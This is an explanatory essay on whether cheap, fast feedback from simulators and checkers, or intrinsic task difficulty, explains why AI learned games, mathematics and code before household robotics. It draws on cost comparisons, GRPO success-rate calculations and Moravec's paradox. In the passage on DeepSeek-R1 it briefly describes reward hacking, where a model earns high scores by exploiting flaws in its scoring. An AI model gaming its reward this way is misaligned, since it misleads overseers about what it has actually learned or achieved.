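# How fast simulators shaped which AI capabilities arrived first

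## The claim that cheap practice set the order of AI progress

The feedback explanation is an account of why artificial intelligence (AI) systems acquired some abilities decades before others. On this account, the early abilities were the ones a system could practise cheaply, in fields where one more try, with a score at the end of it, cost almost no money or time. The main rival account, the difficulty explanation, is that the early tasks were easier for a machine to learn. Both start from the same record:

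- 1992: TD-Gammon, a program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, learned backgammon to expert level by playing against itself.
- 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess.
- 2013: A program from the London company DeepMind learned seven Atari video games, three of them to expert level.
- 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go.
- 2019: DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II.
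- 2019: OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube.
- 2020: OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote fluent prose on almost any subject.
- 2021: OpenAI's Codex wrote short working programs from descriptions in English.
- 2024: DeepMind's AlphaProof helped to reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- October 2026: A San Francisco company was betting that humanoid robots could clean cluttered homes, as Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported.
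- November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported.

Children learn to pick up a cup years before they learn chess, but machines learned these skills in the opposite order. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), which recounts many of the game results, states the puzzle in its title. Newman's *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) still found that virtually all visible progress was in work done inside a computer, and that robotics had no equivalent of ChatGPT. Humanoid robots could sprint and box by then, but The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) described laundry as the real test.

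But the robot hand came a year before GPT-3, so the order is not simply mental skills before physical ones. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) group the hand with the game programs, since both handled tasks that researchers had represented in a simulator with a clear score.

### Learning from examples and from attempts

Most of the later systems on the list are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. Training means changing those values until the outputs are good. Even a game as small as noughts and crosses can show how this works.

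To learn a game by copying people, a network needs training examples, each pairing a position from a person's game with the move the player made. The programmer feeds in a position, compares the network's move with the player's, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the player's move more likely. Silver and Sutton stress that copying is limited because people's games contain only what people already know.

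In reinforcement learning there is nothing to copy. The system tries things, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Its opponent can be a copy of itself, an arrangement that researchers call self-play. For the game program AlphaZero, as Quanta Magazine describes it, a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the same scores will do here. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, so a program can keep a number V for each one, its running estimate of how the game will end for crosses. All the numbers start at 0. The program plays both sides: crosses usually picks the move that leads to the highest V and noughts the move that leads to the lowest, with a random move now and then so that untried positions get a chance. When a game ends with score z, the program adjusts every position that occurred in it:

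V ← V + 0.1 × (z − V)

If a position leads to a win for crosses, its estimated value, V, rises from 0 to 0.1, and after a second win to 0.19. If the next game through that position ends in a loss, V drops to 0.071. One game is weak evidence because its score doesn't show which of up to nine moves decided the result. Over thousands of games, chance effects average out and the good moves can be identified. Go has far too many positions for such a table, so a neural network estimates V instead, including for positions that never came up in training.

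Assigning credit for a result gets harder as the attempt gets longer. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, about rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools, makes the comparison with a language model, whose single attempt may run to more than 100,000 tokens, the fragments of words that such models produce one at a time. Simple reinforcement learning has to identify which of those tokens affected the result.

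Several terms that recur in this debate correspond to parts of the example. The simulator is the few lines of code that hold the grid and place the marks. The environment is everything the program acts in: the grid, the legal moves, their effects and the score. The checker is the routine that tests for three in a row.

An environment can also be physical. Suppose a robot arm that can already place wooden pieces has to learn the same game on a table. The game is as hard as before and takes the same number of rounds to learn. But at one minute per round, a million rounds would take almost two years of nonstop play, while a computer that plays 10,000 rounds a second finishes in under two minutes. The physical and computer versions differ in feedback cost, which is the money and time needed for one scored attempt or one useful example. Intrinsic difficulty is how hard the task is apart from feedback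 cost, and it can be measured by the number of rounds a given learner needs.

Mathematics has a checker as well. Lean, which dates from 2013, is a programming language and proof assistant. Once mathematicians have rewritten a proof as code, Lean can verify it, which spares them much of the repeated checking by hand, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs by the day after the announcement. Human referees could not have read it in that time. Mathematicians themselves now rely on such checks. Tristan Buckmaster held back a result in the 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow because Lean had not yet verified it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

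Few AI systems now start practising with no prior knowledge. In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. A pretrained model will probably open a game of noughts and crosses in the centre without ever having played, because so many people have written that one should. A system's prior is what it knows or tends to do before it starts practising, and a good prior reduces the number of attempts it needs. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker. A human prior is sometimes unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero studied no human games and beat its predecessor AlphaGo, which had studied tens of thousands, by 100 games to zero.

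### The argument in five premises

As an argument, the feedback explanation runs as follows:

1. Learning a capability takes a large number of scored attempts or examples.
2. The price of an attempt or example varies more from field to field than the required number does.
3. Capabilities arrived first in the fields where that price was low.
4. No third factor, such as money, research attention or a biased choice of tests, accounts for the pattern.
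5. Dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause or enable large-scale harm, will arrive in the same way, cheapest feedback first.

The claim depends mostly on the premise that the resources needed for one attempt, c, vary more between fields than the number of attempts needed, N. Learning a capability takes roughly N times c in total. If c differs between two fields by a factor of a million and N by a factor of a hundred, the field with the lower c takes fewer resources, even if it needs more attempts. If the two factors are swapped, the field with the lower N takes fewer. N also varies widely. Irpan (2018), then a researcher at Google Brain, described a system that learned to design neural networks in about 12,800 attempts, where other tasks had taken millions. Each of those attempts meant training a whole network, so N was low but c was high. Whether c varies more than N has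 to be measured, and the three most obvious historical examples are not enough to settle it.

Extrapolating this claim to dangerous capabilities could fail even if the claim is right about the past. A model may pick up a harmful skill as a by-product of harmless practice. For example, it may learn how to break into computers from long training on ordinary programming. The skill's arrival would then depend on how easy the harmless practice is, and a forecaster who looked only at how hard it is to rehearse the harmful act would expect the skill too late.

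Defenders of the difficulty explanation can accept every date in the chronology and the need for practice, but they hold that N varies more than c. Chess, Go and formal proof came early because they have fixed rules and no hidden information, so a learner needs comparatively few attempts. Kitchen tasks involve soft objects, objects hidden behind others and no rulebook, so they would take far more attempts, however easy each attempt was to run. On this view, a task's simplicity explains both its early success and its fast simulator, because the tasks people can quickly write simulators for are those simple enough to write down. The view is compatible with chess looking hard to people, because machines often struggle with what people find effortless, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo starts from the related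 fact that several "grand challenges" of AI, including chess, were solved by systems far less general than people had expected would be necessary.

The two accounts are hard to distinguish because the same features of a task tend to lower both N and c. The Educating Silicon blog essay *Where is the world rich in feedback?* lists what makes self-play work so well for chess and Go. Two items concern c: the game is its own perfect simulator, and it takes little compute to run. Most of the others concern N. Games are short, at about 40 moves in chess and 200 in Go, and each move offers fairly few choices, about 35 and 250. Most games produce a winner, so the learner quickly finds out which version of itself is better. Early success in games with fast simulators is therefore expected on either account. The informative cases are those in which c changed and the task did not, or the other way round.

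### Where the idea came from

The feedback explanation has no single author. Parts of it appeared in early 2018, when reinforcement learning had mastered several games and very little else. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student who trained robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all of these results had come "in settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". A simulator could give her robots basic physics but not the details of touch, so learning to screw a cap on a bottle still took practice with real bottles. In the same month, Irpan listed what the successes of reinforcement learning had in common. The list began with near-unlimited experience and also included self-play, a score the learner cannot game, and rewards that arrive soon after the action. Another item, a problem that someone had simplified beforehand, belongs to the difficulty explanation. OpenAI's bot for the video game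 Dota 2, for example, had played only one character, one against one, in the opening phase of the game.

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Ngo (2020) asked whether a shortage of suitable training environments might delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. On the "easy paths" hypothesis, many environments would push a learner towards general intelligence, while on the "hard paths" hypothesis, such environments are rare. Ngo took the hard paths hypothesis seriously because people had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but training on them had produced specialists. He thought human evolution did little to show that the path is easy, since our intelligence may have depended on many circumstances that happened to coincide, and only creatures for whom they did coincide could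 consider the question.

Ngo's argument is more a precursor to the feedback explanation than a statement of it. He focused on what an AI can learn from its environment and paid little attention to the resources each attempt takes. He did treat the environment, along with computing power and algorithms, as something that can hold progress back. If it were the only constraint, AI would have mastered Go much sooner, since working Go programs existed for decades before AlphaGo.

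Educating Silicon explicitly moves from what environments teach to what feedback costs. The essay followed a December 2024 talk in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that there is only one internet to train on. It argued that once developers have used up existing text, new information must come from testing possible answers with a checker or from contact with the world, so progress should be fastest where scores are quick and cheap to get. A graph in the essay ranks fields by the speed and cost of feedback, with games among the fastest and cheapest and most physical work among the slowest and most expensive. The essay used this idea to explain why OpenAI's model o1 had improved greatly at mathematics and code but hardly at all at writing, and predicted that the skew would last. It did last, at least for mathematics and robots in 2026, though anyone who thought household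 work was intrinsically harder would have made the same forecast.

The essay also includes two concessions that defenders of the feedback explanation sometimes omit. NetHack, an old computer game that provides fast feedback with little computation, remained nearly impossible for language models at the time. Mathematics is also harder to learn than a two-player game, even when checking takes equally little computation, because a proof checker reports only whether a proof is valid, not how to repair one that fails. In 2025 the researcher Jason Wei condensed the general idea into the "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task depends on how easily one can verify the result.

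In April 2025, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, made the broadest version of the claim by dividing the history of AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, programs mastered closed problems with precisely defined scores, but their method did not transfer to open-ended ones. In the era of human data, language models gained breadth by learning from what people had written, but this limited them to roughly human knowledge. In the era of experience, which they thought was just beginning, systems will learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Silver has since founded a laboratory on this idea, Ineffable Intelligence. Its investors Huang and Lin promise a system with no pretraining in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

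The three eras, which seem to rank fields by the source of their feedback, are weaker evidence for the feedback explanation than they appear. The accompanying chart is a sketch whose vertical axis is the share of the field's effort and computation that went into reinforcement learning, so it shows where researchers put their work. If their attention moved first and capabilities followed, attention is a third factor that would have to be ruled out before crediting feedback.

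Silver and Sutton are also less pessimistic about the physical world than the feedback explanation might suggest, because they see scores everywhere in it, such as exam results, heart rates, crop yields and energy bills. But they concede that many of these scores come slowly. A new drug still has to go through long trials, however good the system that designed it, and they suggest that this delay may act as a "natural brake" on the speed at which AI improves itself. The brake would apply only where improvement depends on physical experience, and much AI research takes place entirely on computers.

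## What makes practice and feedback cheap or expensive

How easily a program can practise and get feedback depends on how long each attempt takes, whether it can be restarted, how it is scored and how much chance affects the result. A field may be favourable in some of these respects but not others. A program can play a round of noughts and crosses in an instant, recognise three in a row without help and start again from an empty grid. A drug trial also ends in a score, but it takes years, its patients cannot start again, and chance affects every result.

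### The parts of feedback cost

One factor is how quickly a system can gather practice. *PlayTrain* (2026) describes arcade games that language models wrote for training other AI systems. A machine with four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, runs about 1.07 million steps of these games per second while the learner trains. The speed gain is smaller for simulated robots. *BioAgent-World* (2026) reports collecting 2,200 usable recordings of 11 robot skills in a simulator and another 2,200 by having people steer real robots (teleoperation). The simulator took 7.5 hours on eight GPUs, and the real robots took 36.8 hours. The saving in labour was much greater, with about 3 person-hours for the simulator and 73.6 for the real robots.

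Labour limits how many attempts can run at once. Running more copies of a program only requires renting more computers, but each extra robot usually needs another person. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), one teleoperated demonstration took about 48 seconds of human time, so 2,000 would take almost 27 hours. Producing 2,000 in simulation took about a minute of human time and two and a half hours overall.

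Some of that human time is spent resetting the scene. A computer can reload a saved starting position, but after a real robot stacks cups, someone has to unstack them. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) recorded people steering a two-armed robot through five tasks, such as folding a towel. Each recording took 36 to 65 seconds of the operator's time and yielded only 11 to 28 seconds of data. Some attempts can't be reset at all, since a patient who has taken a drug can't go back to being untreated.

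An unreliable score also limits how much practice is useful, even if each attempt costs little to run. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, a program compared answers to maths problems with the known results and ran the model's code against prepared tests, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For questions without a definite answer, the company trained other neural networks to predict which answers people would prefer. It used those predictions only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored.

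Cheaper computers hardly help if a person has to do the scoring. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model in which computing keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long its effects take to appear. The paper is mainly about checking finished work, but a human grader would slow down training in the same way.

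Practice is also of little use if it differs too much from the real task. Zhang and colleagues had an AI coding agent rebuild five tasks in a simulator, then trained a robot's control system on the simulated movements alone. Trained on the simulator's own images, in which textures and lighting varied at random, the robot succeeded in 26 of 100 real trials. When a video-generating model redrew the same movements to look like the real room, the robot succeeded in 93, compared with 84 after training on human demonstrations. Most of the loss of performance between simulator and reality, which researchers call the sim-to-real gap, came from the images.

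Some scores also give a learner more information than others. A set of 50 software tests is more useful than a single pass or fail, because the learner can tell that a program that passes 30 of them is better than one that passes 20.

### Simulators, checkers and recorded examples

A fast simulator, a good checker and a large body of recorded examples are different advantages. Chess has all of them, but some tasks have only one:

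- **Simulator only:** designing an enjoyable level for a brand-new video game. The game can run a proposed level thousands of times an hour, but no program can reliably score enjoyment, and a new game has no earlier levels to copy.
- **Checker only:** loosening a rusted bolt without snapping it. The result is obvious at once, but rust is hard to simulate and mechanics don't record the forces they use.
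- **Examples only:** writing a letter of condolence. People have written a great many, but nobody has a simulator of grief or an automatic test of whether a letter consoles.

How developers train a model depends partly on whether good attempts are harder to produce or to grade. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training environments. One interviewee said that copying examples is more practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to find. Copying needs only one good attempt, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores. Developers can use the same environment for both methods by saving successful attempts as examples to copy later.

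### Three checklists

Jason Wei's verifier's law, from the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions. Some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. But fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that takes seconds to propose would take years to test. Developers can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance, which replaces work on every attempt with work done once at the start.

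Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a shorter list in November 2025, in which the environment has to be resettable, efficient and rewardable. The RL Feasibility Index (RL stands for reinforcement learning) has eight dimensions. Sorted by what they concern, the three lists look like this:

| | Wei | Karpathy | RL Feasibility Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running attempts | – | A new attempt can start afresh; many attempts are affordable | The setting is easy to simulate; software tools give access to the work |
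| Scoring them | People agree on what is good; a check takes seconds; many checks can run at once; the score tracks quality closely | An automatic process gives the score | A definite method of verification exists; the output is concrete enough to grade |
| Learning from a score | The score ranks solutions by degree | – | Feedback is frequent and detailed |
| Difficulty of the task | – | – | The relevant information is visible; cases vary little; few decisions depend on earlier ones |

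Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the tests researchers have proposed. But Wei also says that a test that doesn't meet the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. So people had selected the tests for easy checking before any AI system took them, and progress on other tasks would have gone largely unmeasured. The law also covers only solvable tasks, which leaves out most of what the difficulty explanation is about. Rodriguez (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Good Environment*, treats verifiability as one property among several. In Rodriguez's view, mathematics, code and board games happen to have all of these properties, while robotics usually has only one or two.

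Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, built the RL Feasibility Index to estimate which jobs AI could learn through reinforcement learning. They took 17,951 tasks in 894 US occupations from the database O\*NET and had Google's language model Gemini 3.8 Flash assess each one. A task that requires a body gets zero. Any other task gets 1 to 10 points on each of the eight dimensions, and the average, S, becomes a score between 0 and 100:

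score = (S − 1) / 9 × 100

An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by their importance to the job.

Data entry keyers scored highest on the index, at 76, followed closely by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56 and construction occupations averaged 8, while 47 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, scored zero. Among tasks that don't require a body, the most common obstacles were the variety of cases and the difficulty of verifying results. Power plant operators and railroad conductors rank higher on the index than on older measures of exposure to AI, partly because instruments show the results of their actions immediately. Chief executives and musicians rank lower because it is harder to agree on whether they have done well. Among tasks that don't require a body, the index differs from the older measures mostly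 on knowledge and creative work, where a language model can save time but the output is hard to verify or the setting is hard to simulate.

The index is useful for identifying where developers could build software environments, but it is weak evidence that easily obtained feedback determines what AI learns. Manual jobs score low because the index gives zero to tasks that require a body (43.9% of all tasks), even though researchers train robots in simulators. The language model's instructions also included the claim that reinforcement learning works best where outcomes are verifiable and settings are easy to simulate, so using the scores to support the feedback explanation is largely circular. Three of the eight dimensions concern the task's difficulty, so a high score may reflect an easy task as much as practice that is easy to provide.

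Language models did all the scoring. GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 ranked the occupations almost exactly as Gemini did, with correlations of about 0.97. That shows the scores are consistent, but all three models followed the same instructions, and Tomei and Klein Teeselink have yet to compare the index with actual automation. Averaging the dimensions is another weakness, because in real training one missing condition can make practice impossible. A task that nobody can verify, with 1 point on that dimension and 10 on each of the other seven, would still score 87.5, well above data entry. Such lopsided tasks are probably rare, since most of the dimensions rise and fall together.

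### What an attempt costs in four fields

The cost of learning is N × c, the number of attempts times the price of each. A second identity gives the elapsed time. If each attempt takes time t, including the reset and the scoring, and k copies run side by side, then:

elapsed time = N × t / k

Building the environment adds a fixed cost that matters less as the number of attempts grows. One can use these identities to compare fields as different as arcade games and medicine.

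If a simulated game lasts 10,000 steps, a dollar buys about 41,000 games on the PlayTrain machine. The machine has four Nvidia H100 GPUs and completes almost 3.9 billion steps an hour. One-year contracts for the H100 cost $2.35 an hour per chip in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, so four chips cost $9.40 an hour.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated what it would soon cost to train a model on one programming task. They expected each attempt to use 500,000 tokens, which would cost $7.50 at $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4. With 64 attempts, a task would cost $480 per training run, or about $2,400 if developers used it in five runs. These figures are probably too high. The price of Grok 4 includes a profit margin, and although Erdil and colleagues took the number 64 from DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's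 own paper gives 16, which would reduce the estimates to $120 and $600. Their company, Mechanize, also makes such tasks, and the estimate supports their argument that laboratories should pay more for them. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of building a task at $200 to $2,000, which adds $0.63 to $6.25 per attempt if the task is used for 320 attempts (64 in each of five runs).

Zhang and colleagues estimate that an hour of usable teleoperation data costs about $290 in labour in North America, excluding the robot and the room. A supplier in China quoted $117 with everything included. That works out to $2.86 or $1.16 per recording, compared with 80 cents for an additional simulated one. These recordings are examples for a robot to copy, but a robot that practised by itself would still need someone or something to reset the scene.

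In *Cost analysis of the TB-PRACTECAL clinical trial on novel tuberculosis treatment regimens*, Gotham, Martin and colleagues (2025) went through the accounts of a trial that Médecins Sans Frontières ran in Belarus, South Africa and Uzbekistan. The trial cost €33.9 million, or €61,460 for each of its 552 patients, and took about five and a half years from the first patient to the last visit. It needed so many patients because one patient's result is weak evidence of which treatment is better. The new treatment worked for 88% of patients and the standard one for 59%, so a recovery is only about 1.5 times as likely under the new treatment.

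| One attempt | Price | Time | Price of 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade game of 10,000 steps | $0.000024 | 0.01 seconds on average, with many games running at once | $2.44 |
| Software task of 500,000 tokens | $7.50 | 83 minutes, assuming 100 tokens a second | $750,000 |
| Robot demonstration, North America | $2.86 | 36 to 65 seconds | $286,000 |
| Clinical trial | €33.9 million | 5.5 years | €3.4 trillion |

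Attempts are cheapest in games and most expensive in clinical trials, as the feedback explanation predicts. But a robot demonstration costs less than an attempt at a software task, so the price of an attempt alone can't explain why AI learned to program before it learned to fold towels. The demonstration costs less partly because it is smaller. It covers less than half a minute of movement, while the half a million tokens in a software attempt may cover a long piece of work. Programming attempts were also much cheaper at first. On SWE-bench Verified, an older test of fixing bugs, they averaged about 20,000 tokens, or 30 cents at the same price per token.

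Running copies in parallel accounts for more of the difference. A company can rent enough computers to run 10,000 software attempts at once, but few could find 10,000 robots and people to operate them. Even unlimited copies can't eliminate the wait, because learning happens in rounds and each round needs the results of the one before. DeepSeek used about 5.3 million attempts in some 650 rounds to produce R1-Zero, a version of its model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The median phase 3 trial, the large study that usually precedes a drug's approval, lasts 3.8 years. At that pace, 650 rounds would take almost 2,500 years, however many trials ran side by side.

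### How difficulty enters the calculation

Both identities contain N, which depends on the difficulty of the task. For example, in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model makes G attempts at the same task, and the method compares each score with the group's average. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the above-average attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the below-average ones. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average, so the model doesn't change.

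Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group, the only kind the model can learn from, is:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

At Mechanize's price of $7.50 per attempt, a group of 64 costs $480 whether or not the model learns from it. Dividing that by the chance of a mixed group gives the average spending needed to obtain one:

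| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group of 64 | Average spending per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 1 | $480 |
| 2% | 0.73 | $660 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | $7,700 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00006 | $7.5 million |

When successes are rare, the spending is close to c/p, the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. In the arcade game, where an attempt costs $0.000024, a one-in-a-million success costs $24. Cheap feedback can therefore make up for much of a task's difficulty, but only up to a point. If a success required 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, a learner that guessed at random would succeed once in 10^20 attempts. At the arcade game's price per attempt, one success would cost over $2 quadrillion.

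Uniform groups are common. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had a small language model attempt 37,970 maths problems eight times each, and for 51.4% of them the attempts all succeeded or all failed. A common remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to generate extra groups and discard the uniform ones, although the discarded groups still use compute. Koyluoglu instead predicted which problems would give mixed results before generating any answers. With this method, training improved accuracy by 5.4 percentage points instead of 4.1, and DAPO needed about twice as many attempts to reach the same accuracy. Neither method helps with problems that the model never solves.

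*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that models performed worse when a larger share of problems had no successful attempt (correlation −0.86). That fits the calculation, but it doesn't show that these failures caused the worse performance, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

The formula applies to methods that compare attempts within a group. The noughts-and-crosses program learns from every defeat, because a loss lowers its estimate for each position in the game. But if it lost every game, all the estimates would sink towards −1 and provide no basis for choosing between moves. Graded scores help both methods because they can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

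Laboratories choose their tasks with these odds in mind. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks that the model always fails, since these can become learnable after it has practised on easier ones. Pretraining can also raise the success rate. If other training lifts a model from 0.1% to 2% on a software task, the spending per mixed group falls from $7,700 to $660, even though the simulator, the checker and the price of an attempt are unchanged.

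## What it means for a task to be hard in itself

The calculations above measure difficulty by N, the number of attempts a learner needs, but few people mean that when they call a task hard. They may mean that an expert needs a long time to do it, or that no fast method for it exists. The claim that AI mastered the easier tasks first can be true on one measure and false on another. The table below applies five measures to three tasks: beating a champion at Go, proving a research-level theorem and folding a basket of laundry.

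| Measure of difficulty | Ranking, easiest first |
|---|---|
| Time a skilled person needs | Laundry, Go, theorem |
| Computational complexity | Go, theorem (laundry has no place in the ranking) |
| Computing power the brain devotes to the task | Go and theorem level, then laundry |
| Length of evolutionary refinement | Go and theorem level, then laundry |
| Attempts a given learner needs | Unknown |
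| Order in which AI managed them | Go, theorem, laundry |

Only the two measures based on the brain put laundry last, and neither separates Go from theorems.

### Time, complexity and attempts

A person folds a basket of laundry in minutes, while a championship game of Go takes hours and a research theorem can take years, yet laundry was not the first of these that AI could do. Human time is a better guide to how hard tasks are for AI within one kind of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of 108 computer tasks such as filing an expenses claim, compares the time a skilled person would need for each task with the average score of five AI models. The models did badly on 76.3% of the tasks that take a person over two hours, 57.4% of the medium-length tasks and 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour. But only 11.1% of the short tasks were easy for the models. For example, a person can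 easily close a pop-up window that drifts around the screen, while a model that works from screenshots clicks where the window used to be.

Computational complexity describes how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, usually in the worst case. Under Japanese rules, working out who can force a win at Go takes time that grows exponentially with board size. Determining whether a mathematical statement has a proof is harder still, since Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do it for every statement. Doing laundry has no standard mathematical formulation, so the theory can't rank it. The theory also concerns perfect answers in every case, whereas AlphaGo only had to play better than Lee Sedol, and mathematicians can choose which statements to work on.

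Settling the dispute between the feedback and difficulty explanations requires knowing how many attempts each task takes to learn, but the known figures are not comparable. AlphaGo Zero played almost five million games against itself before it beat AlphaGo. AlphaProof generated a hundred million formal proofs, and the developers of BioAgent-World recorded about 200 demonstrations for each robot skill. The robots had by far the fewest examples, but they copied people, while the other two systems learned mostly from their own attempts. The robots also met a lower standard, since a robot that can repeat one movement in one room hasn't matched an ordinary person at housework. A fair comparison of difficulty would give one learner all three tasks and hold it to the same standard in each.

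### Moravec's paradox

The two brain-based measures come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He gave the original form of Moravec's paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

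Moravec, in *The Universal Robot*, traced the discovery to the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their reasoning programs. The programs reasoned about as well as first-year college students, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Moravec attributed this gap to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. He estimated that computers of the time were a million times more capable than people at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

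In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

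These figures don't clearly show that perception is the harder skill. Deep Blue used the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second to beat Kasparov, 300 times what Moravec thought a robot would need to find objects in clutter, though finding a shirt is only a small part of folding it. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked why computing power should be the limit when researchers in many of these fields blamed a shortage of encoded knowledge. His doubt has held up well. Moravec had expected robots with a billion operations per second to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010. Computers passed that speed long ago, but robots for housework are still being developed.

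### Erdil's version and its predictions

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) moved the argument from computing power to algorithms. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI and later a co-author of the Mechanize estimate of training costs, put the brain at 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, similar to a single H100 chip. A person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so the brain's learning up to that age uses 10^23 to 10^25 operations. The leading AI models were already trained with at least that many operations and far more data. If people still do some things better, their brains must have better algorithms for those things.

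The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take up 100 terabytes at one byte each. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, which fit into less than a gigabyte. Genes therefore can't specify the strength of every connection, and evolution can only have shaped the brain's layout, its way of learning and some instincts. Erdil calls this the genome information bottleneck. Evolution would have improved the brain's algorithms most for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. Communication is old too, but evolution would have improved it less, because an animal gains little from being good at it if the rest of its species is not.

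Nobody can measure the evolutionary pressure on a skill directly, so Erdil suggested using human variation as a proxy. Nearly everyone walks well, because selection has left little variation in walking, while the best mathematicians are far better than ordinary ones. The larger the gap between the best people and the median person after equal training, the sooner AI should automate the task. In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast, however much they trained. Another replied that gymnastics is not an old skill like walking, and that an ordinary person can walk a marathon in about 4.5 times the record time but would not beat a top chess player even with 4.5 times as long to think. That comparison depends on scoring the marathon by time and chess by who wins, since someone who takes nine hours over a marathon would also lose the race.

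Erdil expected AI to automate four kinds of work relatively early: abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that requires no physical skill, and much of senior management. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later. By late 2026, both ends of this order looked right. Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) contrasts rapidly rising scores on software tests with robots succeeding at only 12% of real household tasks.

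But the feedback explanation predicts the same result for mathematics, software and plumbing. The accounts disagree about management and novels, which draw on skills that evolved recently but provide slow or disputed feedback. Erdil's evolutionary reasoning predicts that AI will learn these early, while the feedback explanation predicts that it will learn them late. Erdil does not rely purely on the difficulty explanation, since *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) also counts the supply of training data and the expense of reward signals among the things that make a task hard to automate.

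*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) turned Erdil's reasoning into scores for about 19,000 O\*NET tasks. Three language models gave each task 0, 1 or 2 points on four factors: how much performance varies between workers, how much digital training data exists, how little the task depends on know-how that people struggle to put into words, and how small the brain's efficiency advantage is. Schaal averaged the factors and counted an occupation's core tasks double. Management, technical and scientific jobs scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs as the least.

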